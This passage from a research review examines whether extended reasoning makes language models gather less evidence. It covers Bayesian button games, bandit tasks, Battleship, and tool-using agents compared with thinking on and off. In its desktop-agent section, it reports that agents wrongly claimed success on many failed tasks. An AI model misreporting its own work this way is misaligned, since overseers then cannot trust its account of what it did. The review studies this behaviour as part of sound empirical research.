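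In the retrieval experiment by Ding and colleagues, corrected confidence improved a thinking model's choice of when to retrieve. This remains the most direct evidence on whether correcting confidence is enough. Together with the training results, it suggests that accurate confidence can help a model choose when to seek evidence, but that the model must also learn to use that confidence. No study described here has trained calibration alone and then measured whether a model stopped at better times.

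### Experiments that also varied reasoning

Some of these studies also changed how models reasoned before deciding, and the effect depended on what the reasoning was about. Aggarwal added a paragraph to the prompt that told models to judge whether a question was knowable before they acted. When models had the full panel of indicators, they answered 54.0% of share-price questions without this paragraph, 10.2% with it, and 47.6% with an instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent. Once a model had labelled a question unknowable, it almost never answered it. Reasoning about what evidence could establish made the models more cautious, though the instruction also gave them a strong hint.

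Aggarwal next fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unknowable questions, using 540 invented cases with written reasoning, mostly about things like dice, coins and timers. The model never committed to an answer on the original share-price questions. On new sets of questions, it distinguished unknowable from answerable ones well when the response format left room for reasoning. When the format asked only for a decision and a probability, the model wrote no reasoning, and its performance varied greatly between training runs. In most of these runs it still rarely committed to an answer, but it often called the search tool, which could not reveal the future. One model trained on a slightly smaller set answered all 48 unknowable questions about cryptocurrency and weather with a definite probability.

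These results suggest that reasoning can prevent both unfounded answers and pointless searches. But the formats differed in more than the space for reasoning, and Aggarwal used the share-price questions with only one of them. In that format, the reply also had to end with a sentence of reasoning, after the probability, where it could hardly have influenced the decision.

In CaRT's medical task, writing out a justification before deciding did not reliably make the model better at telling when it had enough evidence. Adding justifications to training improved its decisions about when to stop overall and made them less erratic. But on a test of paired conversations, where the model had to recognize whether the evidence was sufficient, accuracy was 84.9% without justifications and 66.3% with them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model without justifications had overfitted to this kind of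 example.

The result closest to the hypothesis comes from Zhang and colleagues, who switched thinking on in one of the agents that had kept searching a failing source. On questions where the tool never worked, Qwen3-32B answered from memory 11% of the time with thinking off and 97% with thinking on. The weights were the same, so training differences can't explain the change. Giving up on the tool was sensible on these questions, but the thinking model also answered 47% of the questions where the tool started working again after two failures without seeing a real result.

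Thinking did not make the agent respond to the evidence it had gathered. At the same step, it was about as likely to stop after only useless results as after a run that included a useful one. The difference was 1 percentage point, but with large uncertainty (95% interval −18 to +17). The early stops may have done little harm overall. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode also stopped regardless of how long it had been failing, yet its average success was almost identical to that of the non-thinking version with enforced stopping. Some of that success may have come from better answers instead of better stopping.

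Zhang and colleagues collected estimates of success only from agents with thinking off. Thinking may have made Qwen3-32B more confident in what it remembered, or it may have lowered the confidence the model needed to answer without searching again. It may also have led the model to infer that it was allowed to answer from memory, which the basic instructions did not mention. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, that this was allowed, it also began to answer early regardless of the evidence.

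## Laboratory tasks that separate gathering evidence from using it

In the experiment where thinking made an agent give up on a failing search tool, the researchers could not calculate exactly how much another search would have helped. In laboratory tasks, researchers set every probability themselves, so they can work out which evidence a player should gather and what the player should conclude from it, then score the two skills separately. However, the tasks are games with a few buttons or slot machines, and in most of them the player can't decide when to stop.

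### The four-button task

Guiomar and colleagues designed a game in which choosing evidence earns no points. A player sees four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player knows these probabilities but not which button is the biased one. The number of presses is fixed, between 2 and 15, and the player learns it at the start. After the last press, the player names a button, gaining 100 points if it is the biased one and losing 100 if it isn't. Up to three buttons are hidden in each round, so a player who relies on one favourite must sometimes press another.

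The researchers calculated the best possible play exactly. The best choice at any moment depends only on how many reds and greens each button has shown, which gives 490,314 possible situations in the longest game. They worked backwards from the final answer to find the best press in each situation. A perfect player succeeds in 41.7% of games with two presses and 83.4% with fifteen, and averages 67.8% over all lengths. Guessing succeeds in 25% of games.

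The best rule is to press whichever visible button is most likely to be the biased one, and at the end to name the most likely button overall. Pressing the current favourite is a useful test, even though it may look like seeking confirmation, because a green result counts heavily against that button. A result from an unlikely button seldom changes the final answer. With a weaker bias or fewer hidden buttons, the rule sometimes falls short of the best play, though by less than a quarter of a percentage point in the cases the researchers checked.

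To separate the two skills, Guiomar and colleagues asked how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence that a model had collected. If $S^*$ is the perfect player's success rate, $S$ the model's own, and $S_{\text{Bayes}}$ the rate for a perfect reasoner with the model's evidence, then

$$\text{sampling loss} = S^* - S_{\text{Bayes}}, \qquad \text{inference loss} = S_{\text{Bayes}} - S.$$

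The two losses add up to the model's total shortfall. GPT-5 at low effort, for example, succeeded in about 45% of games. A perfect reasoner with the same evidence would have succeeded in about 61%, and a perfect player in 68%. GPT-5 therefore lost about 16 points by misusing its evidence and 7 by gathering the wrong evidence.

### A short game worked through

After every press, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each button is the biased one. The player multiplies each button's current probability by the chance of the observed colour if that button were the biased one, then rescales the results to sum to one. Here is an invented game with three presses and no hidden buttons.

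| Press | Result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| A | Red | 37.5% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| A | Green | 10.7% | 29.8% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| B | Red | 8.7% | 43.3% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

Button A shows red with probability 0.9 if it is biased and 0.5 if it is not. After the first press shows red, A has a weight of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and each of the other three buttons has 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Dividing by the total of all four weights, 0.6, gives 37.5% for A and 20.8% for each of the others. The green on the second press has a probability of 0.1 if A is biased and 0.5 if it is not, so it more than cancels the red.

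Before the third press, the player can test A again or test a new button. If the player tests B, it will show red 61.9% of the time, and naming B will then be right with probability 43.3%. If B shows green, the player should name C or D and will be right with probability 39.1%. The overall chance of success is 41.7%. Testing A again gives only 29.8%, because even a red would leave A less likely than the other buttons. The player would name one of them whatever the result, so the press has no value of information.

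A player who tests A a third time suffers a sampling loss of about 12 points of expected success, however well it reasons afterwards. A player who tests B, sees red and then names C has gathered the best evidence available but makes an inference loss, because its chance of being right is 24.0% instead of 43.3%.

### What extended reasoning changed

Guiomar and colleagues tested 28 models and 46 people who each completed 100 games. They tested eight of the models at both low and high effort. The table gives losses in percentage points for six of those eight models, and the average for all eight.

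| Player | Sampling loss, low → high effort | Inference loss, low → high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.3 → 6.4 | 15.6 → 1.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9 → 4.1 | 11.4 → 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 → 4.6 | 22.8 → 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.6 → 4.8 | 8.8 → 2.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 9.1 → 7.8 | 21.5 → 5.8 |
| Grok-3 mini | 6.2 → 4.5 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Average of all eight | about 8 → 5.1 | about 14 → 2.9 |
| Humans | 1.5 | 5.8 |

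The average reduction was 10.9 points for inference and 3.0 for sampling. The 95% interval for the difference between them runs from 3.5 to 12.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference also did not arise because models at low effort wasted presses on hidden buttons or gave unreadable replies. When the researchers left out games with such errors, the reductions were 10.4 points for inference and 3.9 for sampling.

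People chose their presses almost perfectly and lost most of their points when drawing a conclusion. Models at high effort drew better conclusions than people but chose worse presses. Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort was the only model whose sampling loss was not clearly higher than people's.

Even so, sampling loss fell in all eight models. GPT-5's improvement of 0.9 points is too small to distinguish from chance with 2,800 games in each condition, but there is no sign that more reasoning made any model gather worse evidence.

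At high effort, gpt-oss-20b used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on each button press and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer, yet its choices of button improved least. The remaining loss therefore does not come from too little thinking about which button to press.

The traces from one 15-press game suggest how the final answers improved. Button A had shown red on three of four presses and C on five of seven. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b's trace mentioned only that C had been red twice, and the model answered C. At high effort, it listed every result, calculated each button's share of reds and correctly answered A. Bayes' rule also gives A the higher probability, 44% against 29% for C. But comparing shares ignores how many times each button was pressed. If A had been red on its only press and C on seven of eight, A would have the higher share, but Bayes' rule would make C almost seven times as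 likely to be the right answer.

The low-effort answer also fits a wider pattern. Guiomar and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each player's choices, with a memory parameter $\beta$ that sets how much weight the evidence from round $u$ still has at round $t$:

$$w_{t,u} = \begin{cases} e^{-\beta(t-u)} & \text{if } \beta > 0,\\ 1 & \text{if } \beta = 0,\\ e^{\beta(u-1)} & \text{if } \beta < 0. \end{cases}$$

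A player with $\beta = 0$ weighs all its evidence equally. With $\beta = 0.5$, the player is forgetful and gives evidence from three rounds ago only 22% of its proper weight. With $\beta = -0.5$, the player is stubborn and gives the first result full weight but the third only 37%. High effort usually moved $\beta$ closer to zero.

This result bears on the lock-in account described earlier, in which a long chain of reasoning entrenches a model's first guess. In the button task, more reasoning tended to reduce the influence of early evidence where the model had been slow to update. But the game supplied new results in every round, whereas lock-in concerns a model that keeps reasoning without new information to correct it.

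### How much of the difference comes from the task

Low-effort models lost about 14 points to inference and 8 to sampling, so they had more to gain from better inference. Even perfect sampling could not have matched the 10.9-point improvement in inference. High effort removed almost four-fifths of the inference loss and somewhat more than a third of the sampling loss. Inference still improved more by this measure, but the gap is narrower than the raw figures suggest.

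Grok-3 mini already drew nearly perfect conclusions at low reasoning effort, and high effort improved only its sampling of evidence. This is only one model, but the result suggests that reasoning may improve whichever skill has room to improve.

Which buttons a player presses also has a fairly small effect on success in this game, so a model can gather evidence quite differently and do nearly as well. A version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters had a sampling loss of 5.4 points, slightly better than GPT-5's at high effort, although its inference was more than 20 points worse than people's. In simulations, Guiomar and colleagues took a statistical copy of the perfect player and weakened one tendency at a time. Making its presses follow the evidence less closely lowered its performance by about 7 points, while doing the same to its final answers lowered it by 39.

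Measures of the presses themselves do show a larger change. For each press, the researchers divided the probability that the chosen button was the biased one by the highest such probability among the visible buttons, so a perfect choice scores 1. The average rose from 0.668 at low effort to 0.754 at high effort. They also compared the probability, according to Bayes' rule, that each chosen button was the biased one. High effort raised this probability by nearly the same amount for presses (18 points) as for final answers (21 points).

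GPT-5 changed especially sharply. At low effort, its presses were almost unrelated to the evidence, and throughout the game the button it pressed had close to a 25% chance of being the biased one. At high effort, this chance rose to 61% by the end of a 15-press game. Yet its sampling loss was almost the same at both effort levels.

The finding that reasoning improves inference more than gathering is therefore well supported for success in this game, as measured by the losses. It is less secure as a description of behaviour, because the models' choice of evidence also changed considerably. Guiomar and colleagues also used only one set of probabilities, and they note that others could change both the size and the nature of the effect. Poor gathering would reduce success far more in a game with one highly informative button and many useless ones.

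### Directed and random exploration

In the button task, a press gives only information. In a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, every choice also earns a reward, so players must balance exploiting the machine that has paid best so far against exploring one they know less about.

Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) defines directed exploration as trying to gather information about options that are uncertain but learnable, and random exploration as adding some unpredictability to the player's choices. Random exploration can also uncover something useful, but only by accident. Directed exploration is closer to evidence-seeking in the sense used here, because the player's uncertainty influences the choice.

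The horizon task separates gathering evidence from using it. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes the design, in which a player faces two slot machines and is told which one to play for the first four choices. In some games the player plays each machine twice, and in others one machine three times and the other once. The player then has either one free choice or six. Researchers focus on the first free choice because they control what the player has seen up to that point.

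*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) applied the task to an early language model. It classifies choosing the machine seen only once as directed exploration. When the player has seen both machines twice, it classifies choosing the one with the lower average as random exploration.

The number of remaining choices matters because information is useful only if the player can act on it. Suppose one machine always gives 50 points, and an untried one always gives either 40 or 56, with both equally likely. With one choice left, the player should take the 50, since the untried machine gives 48 on average. With six choices left, trying the new machine first loses an average of 2 points on that choice but gains an average of 15 over the other five, because the player can stay if it gives 56 and switch back if it gives 40. A player who understands the value of information should therefore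 try the less familiar machine more often when more choices remain. In the data used by *S1CogBench* (2026), a set of cognitive experiments for testing decision models, people tried it 10 percentage points more often when they had more choices left.

*Thinking Under Uncertainty* (Xiong et al., 2026) adapted this design for ten language models. Thinking made the models rely more on the evidence they already had, but did not make them more inclined to seek information. It also made their reported confidence track the difficulty of the choice more closely.

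This combination is informative because the same experiment measures both confidence and evidence-gathering. If models failed to seek information only because they were poorly aware of their own uncertainty, they should have sought more when their confidence became more accurate. They did not, which agrees with the training experiments in which confidence and stopping changed separately. But the result is closer to the weak form of the hypothesis, because the strong form predicts that models will seek less information, not just that they will fail to seek more.

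Using evidence better could also lead a model to gather less of it. A model that follows current averages more closely will choose the apparently worse machine less often, so it will explore less at random. If directed exploration doesn't increase to compensate, the model will learn less about that machine over a long game. This could happen because the model got better at each individual choice, even if it had no tendency to treat its reasoning as a substitute for evidence.

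Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave models exploration and exploitation as separate tasks and found that reasoning models showed the most promise on exploitation. This agrees with the weak form, although differences in training may explain part of the result.

### Experiments in which reasoning increased exploration

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in another bandit comparison, *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. They ran o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a thinking budget, keeping the prompt the same. They then compared the models with records of people who had played the same games.

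In the simpler game, two machines had fixed average payoffs and the player made ten choices. The researchers assumed that a player keeps an estimate of each machine's payoff, $Q_k$, and of how uncertain that estimate is, $S_k$. They then fitted the rule

$$P(\text{choose } k) \propto \exp\{\beta\,[\,Q_k + \varphi S_k + \rho\,\mathbb{1}(k \text{ was the last choice})\,]\}.$$

Here a low $\beta$ means choices are more random, whereas in the button task $\beta$ is the memory parameter. The parameter $\varphi$ is the bonus a player gives to uncertainty, which measures directed exploration, and $\rho$ is the tendency to repeat the last choice.

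At the start of the game, each machine has an expected payoff of 0 with a standard deviation of 10. Trying a machine once reduces its standard deviation to about 3. If $\varphi$ is 0.5, the uncertainty bonus is 5 for an untried machine and 1.5 for one tried once. Leaving repetition aside, the player will tend to choose the untried machine unless the estimated payoff of the tried one exceeds 3.5. With no bonus, any estimate above 0 would favour staying with the tried machine.

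More thinking raised $\varphi$ and generally made choices less random. At high effort, o3-mini's uncertainty bonus was larger than people's, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's moved towards the human level without exceeding it. Asking ordinary models to think aloud also increased their directed exploration in this game. Of the two thinking models, only Gemini was also tested without thinking.

The harder game had four machines whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. A machine the player had abandoned might since have become the best, so the player needed to keep checking. Here too, thinking raised the weight the models gave to uncertainty, but their directed exploration remained far below the human level. Among the ordinary models, Gemini and DeepSeek still had negative values of $\varphi$ when they thought aloud, meaning that they tended to avoid the machines they knew least about.

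These estimates depend on how well the fitted rule describes a language model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues checked this by fitting the same rule to standard bandit algorithms. One of them, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds an explicit bonus for uncertainty, and the fitted rule gave it a large positive $\varphi$. But when the researchers increased UCB's exploration setting, the estimate of $\beta$ fell, as if the algorithm were choosing more randomly. The rule can therefore detect directed exploration, but in agents unlike people it doesn't completely separate that exploration from randomness.

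The result may differ from that of Xiong and colleagues partly because the two experiments measure different things. The horizon task tests whether a player seeks more information when it has more opportunities to use it. The fitted bonus, $\varphi$, measures how strongly a player favors uncertain options over a whole game. A model that came to favor unfamiliar machines regardless of how many choices remain would have a higher $\varphi$ but no larger effect of horizon. The experiments also used different models, and two models are too few to show that thinking generally increases directed exploration.

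A reasoning model had an even larger advantage in an open-ended game. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements such as water and fire to create new ones. The game contains 720 elements, and only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work. In 500 trials, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177 elements, compared with 42 for people and 35 for GPT-4o.

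The researchers analysed each player's choices with two measures. The first, uncertainty, is higher for an element that the player has seldom used:

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}},$$

where $T$ is the number of trials and $t_e$ the number of times the player has chosen the element. After 100 trials, an unused element scores 2.15, and one that the player has used nine times scores 0.68. The second measure, empowerment, reflects how many further discoveries an element is likely to open up. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Both measures influenced o1's choices more strongly than those of any other player.

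Pan and colleagues offer an explanation that is almost the reverse of the hypothesis that extended reasoning suppresses evidence-seeking. They examined models' internal activations and found information about uncertainty in earlier layers and information about empowerment in later ones. They suggest that ordinary models think too fast to explore well, settling on a choice before empowerment can influence it. If that is right, more thinking should help models explore.

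The score alone can't establish this, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than how long they reason. Knowledge of the world, or of the game's recipes, would also raise the number of discoveries, since a player who can predict which combinations will succeed needs less exploration to find them. Uncertainty influenced o1's choices more, which is better evidence that it explored differently, but attributing that to reasoning would require comparing the same model at several levels of effort.

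### A game in which players can stop asking questions

Players of Battleship can decide when they have enough information. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game for a Captain and a Spotter. The Captain tries to sink hidden ships on a board of 64 squares with at most 40 shots. Instead of shooting, the Captain may ask the Spotter, who can see the whole board, a yes-or-no question. The Captain can ask up to 15 questions, which don't use up shots.

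The value of a question, measured as expected information gain, depends on how evenly it divides the possibilities. Suppose the Captain thinks the true answer is "yes" with probability $p$, and the Spotter answers wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\text{EIG} = H_b\bigl(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p\bigr) - H_b(\varepsilon),$$

where $H_b$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event in bits. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. A question that is equally likely to get either answer is then worth 0.53 bits, while one with only a 10% chance of a true "yes" is worth 0.21 bits. A question whose answer the Captain already knows is worth nothing. Llama-4-Scout, a small model without extended reasoning, wasted 18.5% of its questions in this way and GPT-4o wasted 14.6%, while GPT-5 and people rarely did.

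GPT-5 and people each asked about eight questions per game, while GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout asked 14 or 15 and tended to ask them early. GPT-5 also played much better than the other two models. Its targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards hits on ships and penalizes misses, was 0.716, compared with 0.450 for GPT-4o and 0.367 for Llama-4-Scout. These results suggest that GPT-5, a reasoning model, asked fewer questions because it asked better ones and used the answers well.

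Eight questions may not have been enough, however. Asking carried no penalty, so a Captain who used the answers well could not expect to do worse by asking more, and GPT-5 was still missing shots. Grand and colleagues also gave the two weaker models a program that chose informative questions, selected the best shots and decided when to ask. With this help, both used all 15 questions, scored 0.764 and 0.782, and beat GPT-5 in about two-thirds of matched games. Pairs of people who asked more questions also tended to score higher (correlation 0.684).

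This evidence doesn't prove that GPT-5 stopped asking too soon. The program improved the weaker models' aim as well as their questions, and pairs of people who asked more may have been more careful in other ways. But GPT-5 left seven free questions unused while still missing shots, as we would expect if it had stopped too soon.

Even if this was an error, reasoning may not have caused it. The study compared three different models as Captain and didn't measure their confidence when they chose to shoot. Grand and colleagues did vary step-by-step reasoning for the Spotter, whose job is to answer questions. Having the Spotter write a short program to work out the answer raised accuracy by 13.2 points, and adding step-by-step reasoning brought the gain to 14.7 points. This tests how well a model uses what it can see, but doesn't show whether reasoning affects how many questions a Captain asks.

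### What a price on evidence would add

A player in the button task must use every press, and a player in a bandit task chooses which machine to play but not whether to continue. These experiments can therefore support the weak form of the hypothesis but can't test the strong one. In Battleship, the Captain does decide whether to continue, but the experiment doesn't vary the Captain's reasoning.

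Experiments described earlier contain other parts of the necessary design. Ding et al. switched thinking on and off and put a price on retrieval. You et al. set prices and measured confidence but kept reasoning off. The SAFE benchmark put a price on inspecting evidence whose relevance the prompt described. A version of the button task in which each press is optional and has a price could combine these parts, since researchers can calculate the right confidence after every press.

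The perfect player's results indicate how much each press is worth. The third press raises its success rate by 6.8 percentage points, the ninth by 2.7, the tenth by 2.4 and the fifteenth by 1.5. Because a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one −100, each percentage point of success is worth 2 points of score. If each press deducted 5 points, a perfect player who had to choose the number in advance should press nine times. A player who could decide after each result would score higher, by stopping early when the evidence was clear and continuing when it was not.

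A language model that uses evidence less well should follow a different schedule for gathering it. The eight models at high effort had an average success rate 40.0 percentage points higher in games with fifteen presses than in games with two, a gain of about 3 points per additional press. Models that had to answer with a single token gained only 2.9 points, or about 0.2 per press. If each press incurred a penalty equivalent to 1 percentage point of success, the high-effort models should take many presses and the single-token models hardly any. The two groups contain mostly different models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning, but they show that a model that reasons well may gain more from evidence. In a game with such a penalty, a model that took as many presses with thinking on as with thinking off could still be stopping too soon when thinking is on.

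## Agents compared with thinking switched on and off

In two experiments described earlier, switching thinking on made an agent search less. One agent earned more reward as a result, because retrieval carried a large penalty. The other gave up on a failing search tool regardless of what it had found. Researchers have also compared thinking on and off in agents that search the web, run code, operate a computer or talk to customers. They can calculate what each piece of evidence is worth in the button task but not in these settings, so here they usually count tool calls and check whether the agent completed its task.

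An agent that makes fewer calls may have missed evidence it needed, or it may have skipped calls that would have been useless. Task success only partly distinguishes the two, because thinking can improve how the agent uses evidence enough to hide the harm from gathering less of it. None of the further experiments below measured confidence, so they can't show how much of a change in calls came through confidence and how much was a direct effect of thinking.

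### Fewer tool calls and more correct answers

Żywot and colleagues, who described the agent that gave up on an online document without searching, also counted tool calls across whole benchmarks. Their agent has a planner that decides what to do next, and three helpers that search the web, write and run code, and read files. The researchers could switch thinking on for the planner, the helpers or both. The table compares Qwen3-8B with thinking off throughout and with thinking on for the planner only.

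| Benchmark | Tool calls per question, off → on | Accuracy, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (planning and tool use) | 2.7 → 1.1 | 12.7% → 23.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.36 → 0.03 | 42.4% → 58.6% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Fell to 0 | 20.0% → 55.0% |
| MuSiQue (questions that link several facts) | 1.3 to 1.6 in every setting | 11.0% → 14.0% |

With the same weights in both conditions, thinking cut tool calls on GAIA by more than half, but correct answers rose from 21 to 38 out of 165. With thinking on only in the helpers, calls rose slightly, from 447 to 483. Thinking reduced calls only when it was on in the component that chose them.

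On average, the thinking agent dropped tool calls mostly where they had little value and kept searching where searches helped. Its planner almost stopped using tools on science and mathematics questions, which usually contain everything needed to answer them. On MuSiQue, which requires looking facts up, it searched about as often as before. Żywot and colleagues also removed one helper at a time from the thinking agent. Without web search, accuracy fell from 23.0% to 13.3% on GAIA and from 14.0% to 4.0% on MuSiQue, but it changed by only a few points on GPQA and AIME. Removing the code helper made little difference on any benchmark.

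Some of the tool calls that disappeared when thinking was switched on had never returned any evidence. One GAIA question asked what a character says in an online video. With thinking off, the planner called a video-analysis tool that did not exist, got nothing back, and repeated the call until it reached the limit of 15 turns. With thinking on, it determined that the tool did not exist and found the line with a single web search.

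Thinking can also improve the evidence without changing the number of calls. Another question was which type of statistical model two studies of customer retention had in common. Both versions searched once. The non-thinking version used a generic query and picked the wrong type from a broad overview. The thinking version recalled what kind of model one of the researchers was known for, wrote a more specific query and found the answer. But prior knowledge can also make a query worse. In a different case, the thinking planner searched for confirmation of a strong belief about part of the question, while the non-thinking planner searched neutrally and succeeded immediately.

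These averages could conceal many individual mistakes. Żywot and colleagues describe cases in which thinking "substitutes internal rationalization for external verification", but they don't say how common these were. Removing web search measures the value of the searches that the thinking agent made, but provides little evidence about the ones it skipped. The agent still got 77% of GAIA questions wrong after about one call each, so it may often have stopped too soon. To find out, the researchers would have to make it search once more before each answer and score the results again.

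### Search agents trained with thinking on

*Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which less searching went with slightly worse answers. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, each once with thinking mode on and once with it off. They used Search-R1, a reinforcement learning method in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching, and earns a reward if its final answer exactly matches a reference. The models searched a copy of Wikipedia. Search-R1 includes some reasoning either way, so the experiment compares longer reasoning with shorter reasoning.

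The models trained with thinking made fewer searches per run, though Kim and colleagues don't say how many, and spent many more tokens on reasoning. With thinking, average accuracy over seven sets of questions fell from 46.9% to 46.0% for the smaller model and from 49.4% to 47.8% for the larger one. Much of the loss came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts, where accuracy fell from 45.2% to 39.5% for the smaller model and from 48.6% to 44.3% for the larger. On the other six sets, the smaller model's average barely changed.

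If the models had stopped searching too soon, we would expect a loss on questions that need several searches. But scores on two similar sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, changed by between −1.4 and +0.3 points, so the problem was not general. The experiment also didn't penalize searches, so skipping one could save computing time but could not raise the reward.

The token limit may have contributed. Each turn allowed 2,048 tokens, and a model that is still reasoning when it reaches the limit can't send a search query. When Kim and colleagues doubled the maximum length of reasoning, the models reasoned for longer and did not recover. This makes a shortage of tokens a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model that reasons for longer when given more tokens may still run out before it searches. Counting the turns that ended at the limit would help settle the question.

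The two versions of each model also had different weights by the end of training. Comparisons without search training avoid this problem, and in those, thinking usually helped. Thinking raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 28.9% to 33.9% with IRCoT, which retrieves documents between steps of reasoning, and from 29.3% to 31.7% with Search-o1, another search method. (The larger model's results are hard to interpret, because with thinking off it often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.) The models may therefore have learned to search less when they trained with thinking on, rather than searching less as an automatic result of thinking.

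Thinking also worsened results in a different kind of search. In *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a request, such as planning a diving holiday, and searches a library of about 16,000 software tools for the ones it would need. The researchers switched thinking on and off in three Qwen models that had no special training for the task. In the table, recall is the share of needed tools that the model listed, and precision is the share of listed tools that were needed.

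| Model | Recall, off → on | Precision, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.2% → 40.0% | 43.0% → 40.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.5% → 40.0% | 41.0% → 41.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.0% → 27.5% | 46.6% → 28.0% |

With thinking on, the two Qwen3 models missed more of the tools they needed, but the tools they listed were about as likely to be right. Stopping the search early would produce this pattern, but so would finding the right tools and leaving them off the list. Dai and colleagues don't report how many searches the models ran or what the searches returned. They suggest that the extra reasoning steered searches away from the functions the request called for. In Qwen3.6-27B, the share of needed tools that it listed and the share of listed tools that were right both collapsed, so stopping early is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

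In another experiment, Dai and colleagues did record what searches returned. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without a thinking mode, with a reward for each search that found a needed tool. When they removed this reward and rewarded only the final result, the average number of search rounds fell from four to two. The share of needed tools that appeared in the search results fell from 68.0% to 45.6%, and the final lists got worse. The model clearly missed evidence by searching less. Since extended reasoning played no part, the experiment also shows that rewarding only final answers can make a model search too little. Kim and colleagues used that kind of reward for Search-R1, although they did so both with thinking on and with it off.

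Fewer search rounds do not always mean less evidence, because some rounds retrieve more than others. In the main method proposed by Kim and colleagues, a model writes a short program that runs several searches, combines the results and displays only the most relevant documents. On questions about a whole collection of documents, models using this method needed 1.00 to 1.27 rounds, compared with 2.18 to 2.24 for Search-R1. Yet the larger model using it scored 33.0 out of 100 for retrieving the relevant documents, compared with 19.7 for Search-R1. Both methods ran with thinking off. An agent that plans a broad search in advance could likewise make fewer calls and see more evidence, so a study of thinking should record what the agent retrieved as well as how often it searched.

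### Code interpreters and computer tools

People sometimes cite *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* for the claim that agents do better when they think longer and call tools less.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4 and 7 billion parameters to solve problems with a code interpreter. The most accurate models reasoned at length before each call and made fewer calls, and more than 70% of those calls ran successfully. The weaker models called the interpreter often and after little reasoning, and more of their calls failed. The smaller model scored 70.9% on the 2024 AIME problems with the best training recipe and 54.7% with the basic one.

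The researchers compared training recipes rather than switching thinking on and off. The recipes differed in how far each training step could change the model, and the better ones also penalized very long outputs, which could discourage additional calls. The result shows that longer thinking and fewer calls can occur together with high accuracy, but not that thinking caused the fewer calls or the high accuracy.

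Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which already reasoned at length. It was accurate from the start but hardly used the interpreter, and its calls fell to zero during training, even though the reward included a small bonus for each call. They then fine-tuned the model on worked examples of tool use before reinforcement learning. This version used the interpreter actively and did better than the one that had stopped using it, so some of the missing calls would probably have been useful, though the examples may also have improved its reasoning in other ways. The fine-tuned model's final accuracy was only about equal to that of a model without the habit of long reasoning.

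This fits the explanation that a model can learn in training to work without tools and then keep doing so when tools are available. But a model that uses tools badly may do better without them. Before any training in tool use, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 63.3% of the 2024 AIME problems by itself and only 17.9% as an agent with tools. Ignoring the interpreter also matters less than skipping a web search, because the interpreter only helps with the calculation.

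*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 309 desktop tasks and found that the Thinking version used tools more often. The agents could click and type while looking at screenshots, or call text-based tools that acted on a program directly. The success rates below are averages over five runs.

| Measure | Thinking | Instruct |
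|---|---|---|
| Success without tools | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Success with tools available | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Tasks on which the agent called a tool | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| The same, where a suitable tool existed | 23.9% | 13.9% |
| Tasks wrongly reported as successful | 21.7% | 33.0% |

These figures go against the idea that reasoning models generally neglect their tools, but tool calls often weren't searches for evidence. For example, a tool might turn a heading red and return a short confirmation. An agent that made the same change by clicking would see the result in the next screenshot, so it could gather as much evidence without calling a tool.

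Much of the difference in success also arose without any tool calls. The Instruct model never called a tool on spreadsheet tasks, but its success there fell from 17.0% to 7.2% when tools were available. The Thinking model never called one in the media player VLC, where its success rose from 24.7% to 40.0%, accounting for about a fifth of its overall gain. In a later experiment, a training bonus for calling tools raised tool use on spreadsheets from 3% to 33% but did not improve accuracy on new tasks.

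The false success rate bears more directly on stopping, because an agent that wrongly reports success has ended the task when another check might have revealed the problem. The Thinking model wrongly reported success less often, partly because it failed less often. Among failed tasks, it reported success in about 33%, compared with 41% for the Instruct model. This is modest evidence that the reasoning model was better at recognizing unfinished work. Fan and colleagues treat the differences in their results as associations, because the two versions differ in more than whether they reason.

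### Information from users

Customer-service agents often lack information that only the user can supply. In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks such as returning purchases, changing flights and setting reminders, with a simulated user who revealed details during the conversation. They used prompts that required the agent either to call a "think" function before every action or to write a thought before each action in the style of ReAct.

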